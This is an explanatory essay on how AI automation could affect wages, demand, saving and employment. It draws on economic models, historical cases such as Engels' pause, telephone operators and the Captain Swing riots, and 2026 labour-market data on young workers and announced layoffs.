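Jackson and Kanik find a similar period if a single company controls AI. At first, the company's profits are smaller than the replaceable workers' losses, so a tax on those profits can't fully compensate them. But total output rises throughout, and the engineers' growing pay could cover the rest until the profits are large enough.

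Trammell therefore answers Patel's version much better than Kinder's. The programmer's employer may save £90,000 without paying her any of it. A government that wanted to pass on the money would have to work out who had lost a job to AI, and Patel doubts that voters on modest wages would support a $200,000 cheque for a former Meta employee.

Imas considers gradual losses one of the worst cases. If unemployment suddenly rose by two or three percentage points, he would expect an emergency response like the one during Covid. If people instead move into lower-paid jobs over 20 years, it may never look like an emergency.

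Another reason Trammell thinks the window is narrow is that small savings would produce a substantial income. If machines are productive enough to replace many workers, they should also earn high returns for their owners. The worker who is £720 a month short could cover the gap with savings of £28,800 if they earned 30 percent a year, but would need £172,800 at 5 percent. This helps only people whose savings are in assets that gain from AI, and Patel notes that most ordinary Americans' wealth is in their homes, which he thinks are unlikely to gain much. Trammell accepts that the window could be wider for poor countries, because their people start with much less and own little of the global economy.

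## Whether lost wages would stop automation halfway

A common objection to forecasts of full automation is that an economy without wage earners would have no customers. Once machines had taken enough jobs, too few people could afford what the machines made, so firms would stop buying machines. If this is right, automation would stop before it eliminated all wages.

The familiar version of the objection is that people without wages buy less, so firms sell less. The other version is that the money for new machines might run out, because part of it comes from workers' savings, for example through pension funds, and workers who lose their wages can't save. An economy is unlikely to have both problems at once, because spending falls short if the machines' owners save most of their income, while saving falls short if they spend most of it.

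### Too few customers

The futurist Martin Ford made the spending argument in his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel*. Imas quotes its central claim in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*: an economy built on mass markets must eventually decline because people who rely on jobs are "the same individuals who buy the products produced". Replying to a critic online, Ford added that trade between machines can't replace workers' lost spending, since a person still has to buy the finished product. He also argued that firms spend money on equipment only when they expect consumers to buy more later.

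The idea returned in February 2026 with "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a viral essay by James van Geelen, the founder of Citrini Research, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. According to Brady (2026), the essay describes a scenario in which white-collar workers lose their jobs while the owners of compute grow rich. The result is "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate among ordinary people.

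*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms would keep automating even if they foresaw that lost wages would reduce their sales. Suppose a task costs £100 when a worker does it and £30 when AI does it. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay elsewhere, and they spend half their income on the industry's products. Each replacement then costs the industry £35 in sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that replaces the worker saves £70 and loses only £5 in sales, while its rivals lose the other £30.

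Installing AI also costs money. Suppose this cost rises steadily from nothing for a firm's easiest task to £100 for its hardest. Each firm then profits most by automating 65 percent of its tasks, whatever the others do, but their combined profits would be highest if they all automated 35 percent. Automation still raises profits by about £1.60 per task at 65 percent, compared with about £6.10 at 35 percent.

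In a harsher case, AI costs £80 and is free to install. A monopolist would keep its workers, because replacing one would save £20 and lose £35 in sales. If two firms share the market, each saves £20 by replacing a worker and loses only £17.50 of its own sales, so both automate completely and end up £15 worse off per task.

In this model, losing customers makes automation less profitable but doesn't stop it. Output doesn't fall, because a machine produces as much as the worker it replaces and firms cut their prices until they have sold everything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs as a sign of the trap, but accept that displacement hasn't yet been large or fast enough to test this.

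The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half of the £70 saving there, sales wouldn't fall at all. In the £80 case, even the whole £20 saving couldn't replace the lost £35, but the £80 goes to whoever supplies the AI, and the model leaves out how they spend it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that a model with one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers buy less from every industry. They do, but owners and AI suppliers can also spend their money in other industries. To know whether the whole economy would run short of customers, we have to count that spending too.

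### What could replace wage earners' spending

Imas tells a parable about an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over both fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

He also puts the idea into a formula. If B is the spending that people do regardless of their income, and m is the fraction of each extra pound of income that they spend, output is

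Y = B / (1 − m)

Suppose workers spend 90p of an extra pound and owners 20p. When workers receive 60 percent of income, m, the share of each extra pound spent across the economy, is 0.62. If B, the spending that doesn't depend on current income, is 38, output is 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent, which lowers m to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so B rises only to 40. Output drops to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

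In this version, the money that owners save disappears. With these numbers, output would shrink as soon as labour's share fell below 57 percent, a drop of only three points. In practice, savings usually finance investment. An owner who puts her profits into a new data centre pays for chips, concrete and electricians, which supports demand just as a worker's shopping does.

It is harder to say whether investment could grow enough. In a second version of the example, firms invest 15 percent of output before AI arrives and would have to invest more than half of output to prevent a slump. Imas calls that unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable projects. Without those projects, output falls to about 37.

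But AI that can do most work should create many such projects. Imas told Patel that output would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also didn't invest the rest. Patel found it hard to imagine a world with AGI where people didn't want more data centres to run it on. After reading the essay, Trammell had told Imas that its conditions for a shrinking economy were very implausible, and Imas had replied that this was the point.

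Owners may also find new things to buy, such as treatments that extend their lives. Some owners hardly seem to want to consume. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn his Meta shares into spending money but prefers to let the company build data centres. Imas expects governments to step in before output falls, with more social insurance or a public fund that pays dividends to citizens. A basic income would also support demand.

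Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects to Ghost GDP because every dollar of output is income to someone. This is right, but output and income can fall together, so it doesn't rule out a slump. His better argument is that the Ghost GDP essay depends on consumer spending collapsing while AI investment booms, but doesn't address how much of the gap the investment fills. He also points out that lower prices lead people to buy more.

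Ford's answer, that firms invest only if they expect to sell something to people later, is also partly right. But firms can invest without a mass market, since a thousand rich people who want private space stations can keep many factories busy. And if some owners want more machines for their own sake, investment doesn't have to lead to consumer goods.

A slump is most likely when layoffs happen faster than owners and governments can respond. Households cut their spending in the month their wages stop, but investment that could replace that spending, such as a new power station, takes years to plan and build. Central banks usually fight a slump by cutting interest rates, which makes borrowing for investment cheaper, but they can't cut them far below zero. If owners still want to save more than firms want to borrow at the lowest possible rate, output falls until people have less to save. Albrecht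 accepts that such downward spirals sometimes happen, though he thinks markets usually dampen them. Imas expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it.

Preventing a slump would protect output much more than workers' income. In Imas's first example, workers' income falls from 60 to 2.6. It would still have fallen to 5 if output had stayed at 100.

### Too little saving to pay for machines

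*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models an economy in which each person lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work and always invest half their wages in machines and in their own skills. The old live on the returns and spend everything before they die. Machines can replace the young but not skilled older workers, who become more valuable as machines improve.

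In the paper's example, each machine suddenly becomes as productive as ten old ones. The spending amounts in the table are calculated from the paper's figures for wages and output.

| | Before | When the better machines arrive | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a young worker | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |
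| Spending by the young | 2.55 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Spending by the old | 13.01 | 49.35 | 20.63 |

The people who are old when the machines improve receive a huge windfall. The young earn half as much as before, so they can buy fewer machines and less training. Output then falls by more than half from its peak, and the next generation starts work in an economy with less capital and skill. Lifetime wellbeing settles at 4.58, down from 5.76, on an index that gives youth and old age equal weight.

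This is a serious loss, but automation hasn't stalled. There are half as many machines, each ten times as productive, so they do five times as much work as before. Output is still a quarter higher than at the start. The misery in the title is poverty in youth followed by a richer old age than earlier generations had, which is bad for young people who need to house and feed children.

Sachs and Kotlikoff show that the government could make every generation better off by taking about a fifth of the machines from the old when the windfall arrives, keeping those machines running and paying the income they earn to each new generation of young people. The index would then settle at 16.4. The old would keep most of their windfall, and the young could afford to save again.

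Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues developed the idea further in *Robots Are Us*, using a model in which output can end up below its starting level. Programmers write code that lasts, so their old code eventually reduces demand for their work. Imas reports one simulation in which national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it began. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent and wages fall by a quarter. When people save much more of their income, the same technology makes them permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) likewise found in *Robots* that harm is more likely when the saving rate is low. They also found cases where a small improvement in robots hurts later generations but a large one helps them.

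All these results depend heavily on income moving from people who save to people who spend. In practice, the owners who gain most from AI are likely to be rich, and rich people tend to save more of their income. This makes a shortage of savings less likely than in the models, but weak spending more likely. Each period in these models lasts 30 years or more, so governments and pension funds would have a long time to react.

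In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) models people who save at different rates depending on their wealth and their risk of losing skilled work. In his pessimistic scenario, automation lowers both consumption and the capital stock. In his optimistic one, it raises both, because productivity grows more and ownership is broader. Rough American data put the present economy near the boundary between the two. But in the pessimistic scenario, Bayraktar also assumes that automation makes existing equipment obsolete, so capital loses value about three times as fast as it would without automation. He chose that rate as a stress test rather than estimating it, so the scenario is weak evidence that savings will run short.

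### When machines pay for more machines

If the income from machines can pay for further machines, automation no longer needs workers' savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, by Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman, works out when this happens. Their model includes ordinary capital, human labour and artificial labour, such as AI agents and robots. Artificial labour does the work of people, but investors can own it and build more of it, as they can with capital. The economy reaches what they call breakaway when

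savings from capital and artificial labour ≥ cost of maintaining and extending automation

Suppose an economy produces £100 billion a year, of which £40 billion goes to the owners of capital, £20 billion to the owners of artificial labour and £40 billion to workers. Both groups of owners save 30 percent of their income, and workers save 10 percent. Maintaining the machines and automating the next set of tasks costs £20 billion. The owners together save £18 billion, so they need £2 billion of the workers' savings. If automation then moves £10 billion from wages to artificial labour, the owners save £21 billion and can cover the £20 billion themselves.

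This could happen even if output fell to £97 billion. If capital still received 40 percent and artificial labour received £30 billion, owners would save £20.6 billion, which would be enough. Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can move an economy towards breakaway while making it less productive, as long as enough income shifts to owners. Breakaway can also come long before full automation, while people still do many essential tasks.

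Automation might still slow down as fewer tasks remain. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1 percent of all tasks costs five times as much when people do 10 percent of them as when they do half. If owners' savings don't keep up with this cost, automation slows down until they do. The cost rises less if the economy can automate the last tasks more slowly.

The effect on workers depends partly on how easily artificial labour can replace them. If capital receives 40 percent of income, adding more artificial labour to tasks it already does raises total wages when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 2.5, and lowers them when it is higher. Extending artificial labour to new tasks leaves people with less of the work.

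Near full automation, total labour income can shrink towards zero while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs, each made up of ten essential tasks, and a job needs a person until machines can do all ten. If machines can do 99 percent of tasks, and the tasks they can't do are scattered at random, about 96 jobs still need people. At 99.9 percent, about 10 jobs do. If total labour income meanwhile falls from £4.8 million to £480,000, average pay stays at roughly £50,000 per job. If better tools doubled the value of the remaining work, pay per job would double, but total labour income would still fall by four-fifths.

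The figure is pay per job, not per person, so it makes workers' prospects look better than they are. If all 1,000 people still wanted to work and shared the last ten jobs equally, each would earn £480. Edhan and Hellman note that if total labour income falls to zero while the supply of labour stays the same, the wage for a unit of human labour also falls to zero. A few people could keep high pay only if something such as a licensing requirement stopped others from competing for their jobs.

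Edhan and Hellman assume that the economy sells whatever it produces, so breakaway answers the objection about saving but not Ford's objection. Automation could still stall if owners saved more than they were willing to invest, or if the last tasks cost more to automate than owners could save. But owners who invest their savings in new machines create demand for those machines. Such an economy could keep automating while most people earned almost nothing, and its firms would have no commercial reason to stop.

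## What has happened to displaced workers

If lost wages don't stop automation, displaced workers have to find other work. Total employment usually recovered eventually after the earlier shocks that economists have studied. But many of the people who lost their jobs earned less for years or decades, and much of the recovery came from younger people who had never held the old jobs. The evidence on AI is only a few years old, and so far it is mostly about people who can't get a first job rather than people who lose one.

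### Engels' pause

In Britain, output per worker grew during the first half of the nineteenth century while real wages stagnated. Wages grew in line with productivity only after mid-century. *Engels' pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen, finds this pattern in national figures for 1760 to 1913. Allen named the period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in 1845. Allen's earlier paper, *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (2005), estimates that GDP per worker rose 37 percent between 1800 and 1840, while the profit rate doubled.

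A boy who started work at 15 in 1800 was 55 by 1840, so the pause in wage growth lasted most of his working life. His grandchildren did much better. Some trades fared far worse than average. Handloom weavers' earnings collapsed as power looms undercut them, while mechanics who could build and repair the looms were in demand.

Allen thinks the new technology made capital more valuable, so owners of capital earned high profits and reinvested part of them. Wages rose once investment had caught up. This resembles the race between automation and investment in Korinek and Suh's model, except that in Britain it took decades.

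The economic historian Nicholas Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but he denies that labour's share of income changed much. Both can be true because a worker's real wage depends on three things:

real wage = labour share × output per worker × (price of what the economy makes ÷ price of what workers buy)

If output per worker rises by 37 percent and the real wage doesn't change, the labour share multiplied by the price of output relative to the price of what workers buy must fall by 27 percent. If only the labour share fell, it would drop from, say, 60 percent of income to 44. If it stayed at 60, the things workers bought must have become 37 percent more expensive relative to what the economy made.

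Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical example of machines sharply reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere". If he is right, the period is weaker evidence that automation takes income from labour, and stronger evidence that workers can gain little from cheap manufactured goods while food and rent stay expensive. National figures can't show how much of the stagnation was due to machines, because Britain was also at war with France for much of the time until 1815, its population was growing fast, and tariffs kept grain expensive until the 1840s.

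### The telephone operators

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a study of American telephone operators, comes closer to isolating the effect of a machine. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. It converted different cities in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare women in cities that had just converted with similar women in cities that hadn't. After a city converted, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs had made up about 2 percent of young women's employment.

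Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, even though many of them were looking for work during the Great Depression. More of them became secretaries, typists and waitresses, and some went into kinds of work that hadn't existed before.

The women who were operators when the machines arrived did worse. Many changed their surnames when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to link their census records across ten years. Many would also have stopped working on marriage anyway, so the comparison with operators in other cities is essential. They found that operators whose exchange had switched were more likely than that comparison group to be in a lower-paying occupation or out of work ten years later. The census comes only once a decade, so the study can't trace their pay from year to year.

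The conversion was also slow, taking AT&T nearly a century to complete. Inventors had built mechanical switches in the 1880s, but operators still made up more than half of the company's workforce when it began to replace them in the late 1910s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay largely to how much of its business AT&T had organised around operators. Because the change was gradual, a girl choosing a career in 1925 could see operators being replaced in the next city and learn to type instead.

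### After a mass layoff

Tax and payroll records show more precisely what an individual loses. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) used such records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s. It compared people who left an employer after at least six years, while it was shedding a large part of its workforce, with people who had similarly long careers but kept their jobs.

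The displaced workers' earnings began to slip about three years before they left their jobs, probably because their employers were already cutting hours and overtime. Earnings then fell sharply, partly recovered, and settled about 25 percent below what these workers would otherwise have earned. Men and women of all ages had such losses, as did people who found work at a similar firm. Part of the old wage apparently depended on the particular job, for example on seniority or skills that other employers didn't need. Losses were larger where the local labour market was weak.

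*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), examined how earnings losses after layoffs vary with the state of the economy. They used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men who had been with a larger employer for at least three years before it made mass layoffs. They added up the losses over 20 years, discounting later losses by 5 percent a year. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8 percent. Spread evenly over the 20 years, those losses come to about 11 and 22 percent of the old wage every year.

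These figures apply to people with steady jobs at established firms, who have the most to lose. They may also be somewhat too high, because they compare displaced workers with people who never lose their jobs, who are luckier than most workers. Firms make mass layoffs for many reasons besides automation, but a worker with 20 years' seniority loses it whatever the reason, and his prospects depend mainly on who else is hiring.

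Neither team studied the young people who might have been hired at those firms. Evidence on people who start work in a slump suggests that they recover faster than displaced workers. Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first. Half of the gap closed within five years and the rest within ten, largely because the men moved to better employers. Workers can recover this way only if better employers start hiring again.

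### Towns that competed with Chinese imports

Imports from China put many people out of work in the same places at about the same time. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and measured how heavily each relied on industries where Chinese imports were growing. Changes in American demand could also have affected imports, so the paper used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China itself.

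Between 1990 and 2007, places more exposed to import competition lost more factory jobs, and more of their residents became unemployed or stopped looking for work. Wages also fell outside manufacturing, as local services had fewer customers and more job applicants. Import competition accounted for about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment over those years. Government transfers to the affected places rose, but they offset only a small fraction of the lost earnings.

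The growth of Chinese imports levelled off around 2010, but the same economists found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that the imports were still keeping employment rates and incomes lower in the exposed places in 2019. *Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, looked separately at towns and at the workers who had been there when the imports came. After 2010 the number of jobs in exposed towns more than recovered, although a smaller proportion of residents had one. Most of the new jobs went to people who had been too young to work when the shock hit, as well as to immigrants, women and graduates. They worked in hospitals, schools, shops and hotels, often for low pay. Few of the former factory workers moved into these sectors, and they didn't move away either.

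A machinist who lost his job at 45 would not have experienced the recovery that appears when one compares only the number of jobs in these towns in 2000 and 2019. Import competition differs from automation in that a factory that moves to China takes its maintenance and engineering jobs with it, while an automated factory would keep them. But the episode shows how little workers sometimes move between places or occupations, even when the national economy offers plenty of other work.

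### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Software development and customer service rank high.

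Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had also grown by 10 percent. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

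Total employment can stay healthy despite such a large gap because the gap affects few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs therefore amount to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample.

Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than firing existing staff. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs over these years, just as other workers did. Base pay hardly changed. That differs from Autor and Thompson's forecast of lower entry-level pay, and from models in which the whole loss comes through lower wages. Firms may find it easier to leave a junior post vacant than to offer a lower salary for it.

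The effect of AI on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Anthropic's model Claude to separate uses that take over a task from uses that help a person with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI commonly takes over tasks, but not in those where it commonly helps with them. Among workers over 40, employment grew somewhat faster where AI mainly helps. One would expect this age pattern if AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience.

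The gap shrinks, however, when the comparison accounts for education. For firms with records going back to 2018, the table shows the change in employment in the most exposed group of occupations minus the change in the least exposed group, in percentage points.

| Age | Simple comparison | Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
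| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

The figure of −9.1 is hard to interpret, and it is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. If demand for young graduates fell for some unrelated reason, the simple comparison overstates AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the Covid pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, although the gap had mostly closed by late 2022. National surveys show a smaller divergence than the data from ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, because the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms.

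### Studies that find little effect

Larry Fink warned in 2026 that that year's graduates might face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), using the national survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with graduates in earlier summers, older graduates and young people without a degree. None of these comparisons showed a significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment. They also found no significant rise using a broader measure, which includes people who want a job but aren't officially counted as unemployed and is nearly two percentage points higher.

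These results are more consistent with the payroll data than they appear. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café is missing from the exposed occupations in ADP's records, but the survey counts her as employed. The survey also includes far fewer young graduates than ADP does, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. New graduates have a higher unemployment rate than workers overall, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. One engineering graduate NPR interviewed had sent about 450 applications and received no offers.

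An earlier Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), identified which workers used AI by surveying 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than 1 percent. But the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI to draft text or answer questions, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of systems that can complete a day's programming without help.

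### Jobs and unemployment in late 2026

The American labour market was weak in autumn 2026, but not in the way mass displacement would suggest. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4%. Later data reduced the estimated gain for September from 60,000 jobs to 3,000 and for October from 165,000 to 144,000 (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026).

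Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0 percent, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. The unemployment rate is the share of people in the labour force, meaning those working or looking for work, who don't have a job, so it can fall when people give up looking. The labour force shrank by about a million over the year. If all of those people returned and were unemployed, the number of unemployed would rise from 6.9 million to 7.9 million and the rate would be about 4.6 percent, still low by historical standards. Some of the million may have retired or left the country, so this probably overstates hidden unemployment.

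The November job losses don't closely match what AI can do. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI, construction gained 8,000, and healthcare gained 17,000. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so the average worker lost real income even while employed. The economist Heather Long described this as a "low hire, low fire" labour market. Slow hiring is hard on young people who need a first job, whatever part AI has played in it.

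### Why announced layoffs are a weak measure

News reports often measure displacement by AI with figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It collects employers' announcements of job cuts and records the reasons they give. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the year's total so far to 142,393, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. CME Group (2026) gives the figures for May.

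| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40 percent |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3 percent |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28 percent |

AI systems didn't get worse between May and October, so the swings mostly reflect which large companies happened to make announcements and how they explained them. Challenger can't check these explanations, which could overstate or understate AI's role. A chief executive whose sales are falling may prefer to cite AI because it makes the company look efficient rather than troubled, while another may avoid mentioning it for fear of angering staff and customers.

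Announced job cuts are also only plans. The household goods company Procter & Gamble intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and cites AI as one reason, but many of those workers may retire or leave before the company has to dismiss anyone. A firm that stops hiring junior staff makes no announcement, so if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that AI mostly reduces hiring, counts of announced layoffs miss the main effect.

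Employers blamed AI for more job cuts in 2026, even though they announced fewer cuts overall. They announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of the year, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of that drop came from the government, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025. The share of cuts blamed on AI rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent, or 142,393 jobs, which is fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

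The reports are more useful for showing where employers plan to use AI. Technology companies dominated earlier in the year, but consumer goods makers and insurers did in November. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008, during the financial crisis. The insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. If many more industries follow, comparisons between them will be less informative.

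### When most sectors are affected at once

Most of the studies above compare people who were exposed to a shock with people who weren't. This works well when the shock affects only the exposed group, but it can be badly misleading when the effects spread to the other group. Suppose 100 people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If AI pushes 10 people out of the exposed occupations and they all find jobs in the others, employment is 90 in the first group and 110 in the second. The comparison shows an 18 percent gap, although nobody is out of work. If AI instead eliminates 10 jobs in each group, the comparison shows no gap, although 20 people have lost their jobs.

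Both errors could affect the payroll figures. Some of the 10 percent growth in less exposed jobs may consist of young people who would otherwise have become programmers, which would make 19 percent an overestimate of the jobs lost. Young people as a whole still had about 2 percent fewer jobs than in 2022, so other occupations haven't absorbed everyone. As AI spreads to more occupations, the gap could narrow while the total loss grows. The comparisons between telephone cities and between American towns have the same limitation.

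National statistics include everyone, so they would eventually show a general loss of work, but the cause can't be determined from them alone. A slump, an ageing population and automation can all reduce employment. The clearest sign of a general loss from AI would be several years of falling employment and a falling labour share of income while output kept growing quickly. The record low labour share in 2026 fits that pattern, but a 4 percent unemployment rate doesn't.

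People who expect recovery can point to two centuries in which it always came. British wages eventually grew with productivity, young women found other jobs when telephone switchboards were automated, and towns that lost factories gained hospitals and shops. This record is good evidence that a machine can eliminate an occupation without reducing the total number of jobs.

But in every one of these cases there was other work that machines couldn't do. A woman who might have become an operator could become a typist because no machine could type a letter from dictation. Davis and von Wachter found that similar men lost twice as much when other jobs were scarce, which suggests how much this matters. Automation in most sectors at once could make other jobs scarce for much longer than a recession does. However, people spend less in a recession, whereas successful automation could increase spending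 on services that people still provide. Even so, the experience of former factory workers suggests that many displaced workers wouldn't take the jobs this created.

Speed also affects who bears the loss. If careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age, 2.5 percent of its workers retire each year. It can lose a quarter of its jobs over ten years without dismissing anyone if it stops hiring. The young then have to find other work, as they did when the switchboards closed. If the same quarter disappears in two years, retirement covers only a fifth of the losses, and the rest fall on people who already have mortgages and years of seniority. So far AI's effect looks more like the slower decline. But if most occupations stop hiring in the same decade, young people will have few others to enter, even if nobody is laid off.

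## From lost income to political and social upheaval

Some people who lose their wages, or never start earning any, will look for a political remedy. Upheaval can mean protest, including machine-breaking, or votes for radical change. It can also mean a lasting loss of political power for ordinary people, which could happen without any rioting.

Lost income leads most directly to protest. A labourer with no winter work and no savings has little to lose by rioting, and smashing the machine that replaced him might even bring the work back. Lost status is more likely to change votes. A former factory foreman who now stocks shelves may have enough to eat and still back a party that promises to punish whoever he thinks took his job. Blocked prospects mostly affect the young. A graduate who borrowed money to learn programming and can't find a first job may well feel cheated, even though payroll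 records would show no lost earnings. People lose political power if they give up on politics, or if employers and governments stop needing their work.

### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

The clearest evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from the English countryside. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so a farmer who had one needed far fewer men. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. The rioters signed threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

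*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares the locations of threshing machines mentioned in newspapers and farming surveys with those of the riots, across 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent in the rest.

That gap could be misleading, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only crop worth threshing by machine, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soils rather than heavy clay, so parishes with light soil had more machines. These parishes had been no more prone to unrest before 1830, but they had more riots afterwards. Caprettini and Voth estimate from this pattern that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

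The direction of this result is convincing, but the number is too high to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.308 riots. At 6.4 riots per machine, machines would have caused about 0.4 riots per parish, more than the total that occurred. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 10, so the true figure may be near the bottom of that range. The records also miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement that mentioned one. Each recorded machine therefore probably represents several real ones.

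Machines alone were not enough to cause the riots. They had been spreading quickly since about 1810, and the riots came after a wet summer, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. It also mattered whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which families used to keep a cow. These last comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are only suggestive, but they imply that automation is more dangerous politically when it reaches most sectors at once, because nearby towns then have no jobs to spare.

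Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing machines were an unusual case. They quickly took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most counties and created hardly any skilled jobs. AI has so far mostly reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, which is a much smaller shock.

### Robots, unemployment and votes

People who lose work today can respond by voting, which hardly any farm labourers could do in 1830. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American local labour markets by their exposure to industrial robots. They found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where exposure was greater, even after allowing for imports and offshoring. They estimate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election.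 Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect from robots could have decided the result, as could many other factors.

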